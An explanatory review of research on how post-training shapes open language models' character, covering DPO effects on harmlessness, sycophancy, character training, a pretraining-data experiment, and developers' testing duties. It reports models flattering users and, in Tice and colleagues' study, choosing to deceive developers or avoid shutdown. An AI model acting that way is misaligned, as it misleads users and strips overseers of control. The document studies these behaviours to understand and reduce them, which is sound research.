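A model's refusal rate is weak evidence of its character, meaning the values and manner it shows across many situations. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested whether models favour harmless options over harmful ones. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, this preference rose sharply during DPO, even though Bhalla and colleagues found that the model became more likely to comply with harmful requests at that stage. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 32B Think, also went through DPO but showed no such rise, possibly because its preference data ranks the quality of reasoning rather than an assistant's conduct.

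Researchers can also mistake refusals for values, because a model that declines many questions may appear to care about safety when it is only cautious. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a longer account of Sun and colleagues' work, introduces a test designed to reduce this problem.

Honesty is a separate issue, since a model can refuse every dangerous request and still mislead people on ordinary ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B went along with users to please them more than twice as often after DPO. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more of this sycophantic agreement than training on pairs judged by GPT. Bhalla and colleagues trained a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same preference data and saw little change in general sycophancy. However, they used a broader set of 15 tests,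 on which the supervised checkpoint was already very sycophantic. They did find that the model had begun to praise people for nonsensical physics questions.

Some open work trains character directly. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya and colleagues wrote descriptions of 11 characters and trained three small open-weight models to adopt them. They first had a larger model answer prompts in character, then used DPO to train the small model to prefer those answers to its own. Next, they trained the small model on its own reflections about its character. It was harder to make the models drop these characters with a prompt than characters assigned by instructions alone, and the models' general ability hardly changed.

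Bhalla and colleagues used their adjusted loss to make a model more playful. Stronger adjustments made it more playful but steadily lowered its general ability.

### Do earlier tendencies survive post-training?

Tice and colleagues tested whether a base model's tendencies come partly from what its training text says about AI. They trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the material about AI. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which involved something like deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. These are the shares of such misaligned choices:

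| Material about AI | Main questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% added about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| 1% added about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 9% on the main questions is partly due to training on added documents that described similar situations. The drop from 40% to 6% on the held-out questions is better evidence because no documents matched them, although these questions used the same two-choice format.

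The team then gave every version the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model also trained on documents about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on stories of misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, so post-training doesn't simply preserve the effects of earlier training.

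This was also a fairly easy test for the earlier tendencies to survive, because the post-training examples covered misuse rather than deception or power-seeking, and there was no reinforcement learning. Training directly against deception might remove much more of the difference. Each version came from a single training run.

Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, with 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training compared with 13.2%. The versions with added documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on the benchmark average, though part of that drop may be random variation between runs.

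### How much testing do open developers owe?

People who favour lighter duties for developers argue that a release should be judged only by the risk it adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this case in 2024, proposing that researchers compare the risk of an open model with that of closed models and existing tools such as web search. A small model that is weaker than dozens already available adds little risk. Expensive testing requirements would also fall hardest on nonprofits and universities, whose fully open models make studies like Goodfire's possible. Since anyone can retrain the weights, the company that puts a model into a product is better placed than the original developer to test the version its customers will use.

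One argument for heavier duties on developers is that an open release is permanent. A company can patch a closed model overnight, but it can't withdraw copies of an open one. Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that for some highly capable models the risks of open release may outweigh the benefits. Many users also run models unmodified and have no means of testing them. Comparing each release only with the previous one can also miss a large increase in risk that builds up through a series of small ones.

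These arguments support different tests for different models. Any developer able to train a model can measure harmful compliance and over-refusal, since this takes only a few thousand short answers, and doing so protects people who use the model unchanged. Testing deliberately modified versions takes much more expertise and computing power. It makes little sense for a 1-billion-parameter research model, but there is a strong case for it when an open model is nearly as capable as the best closed ones.
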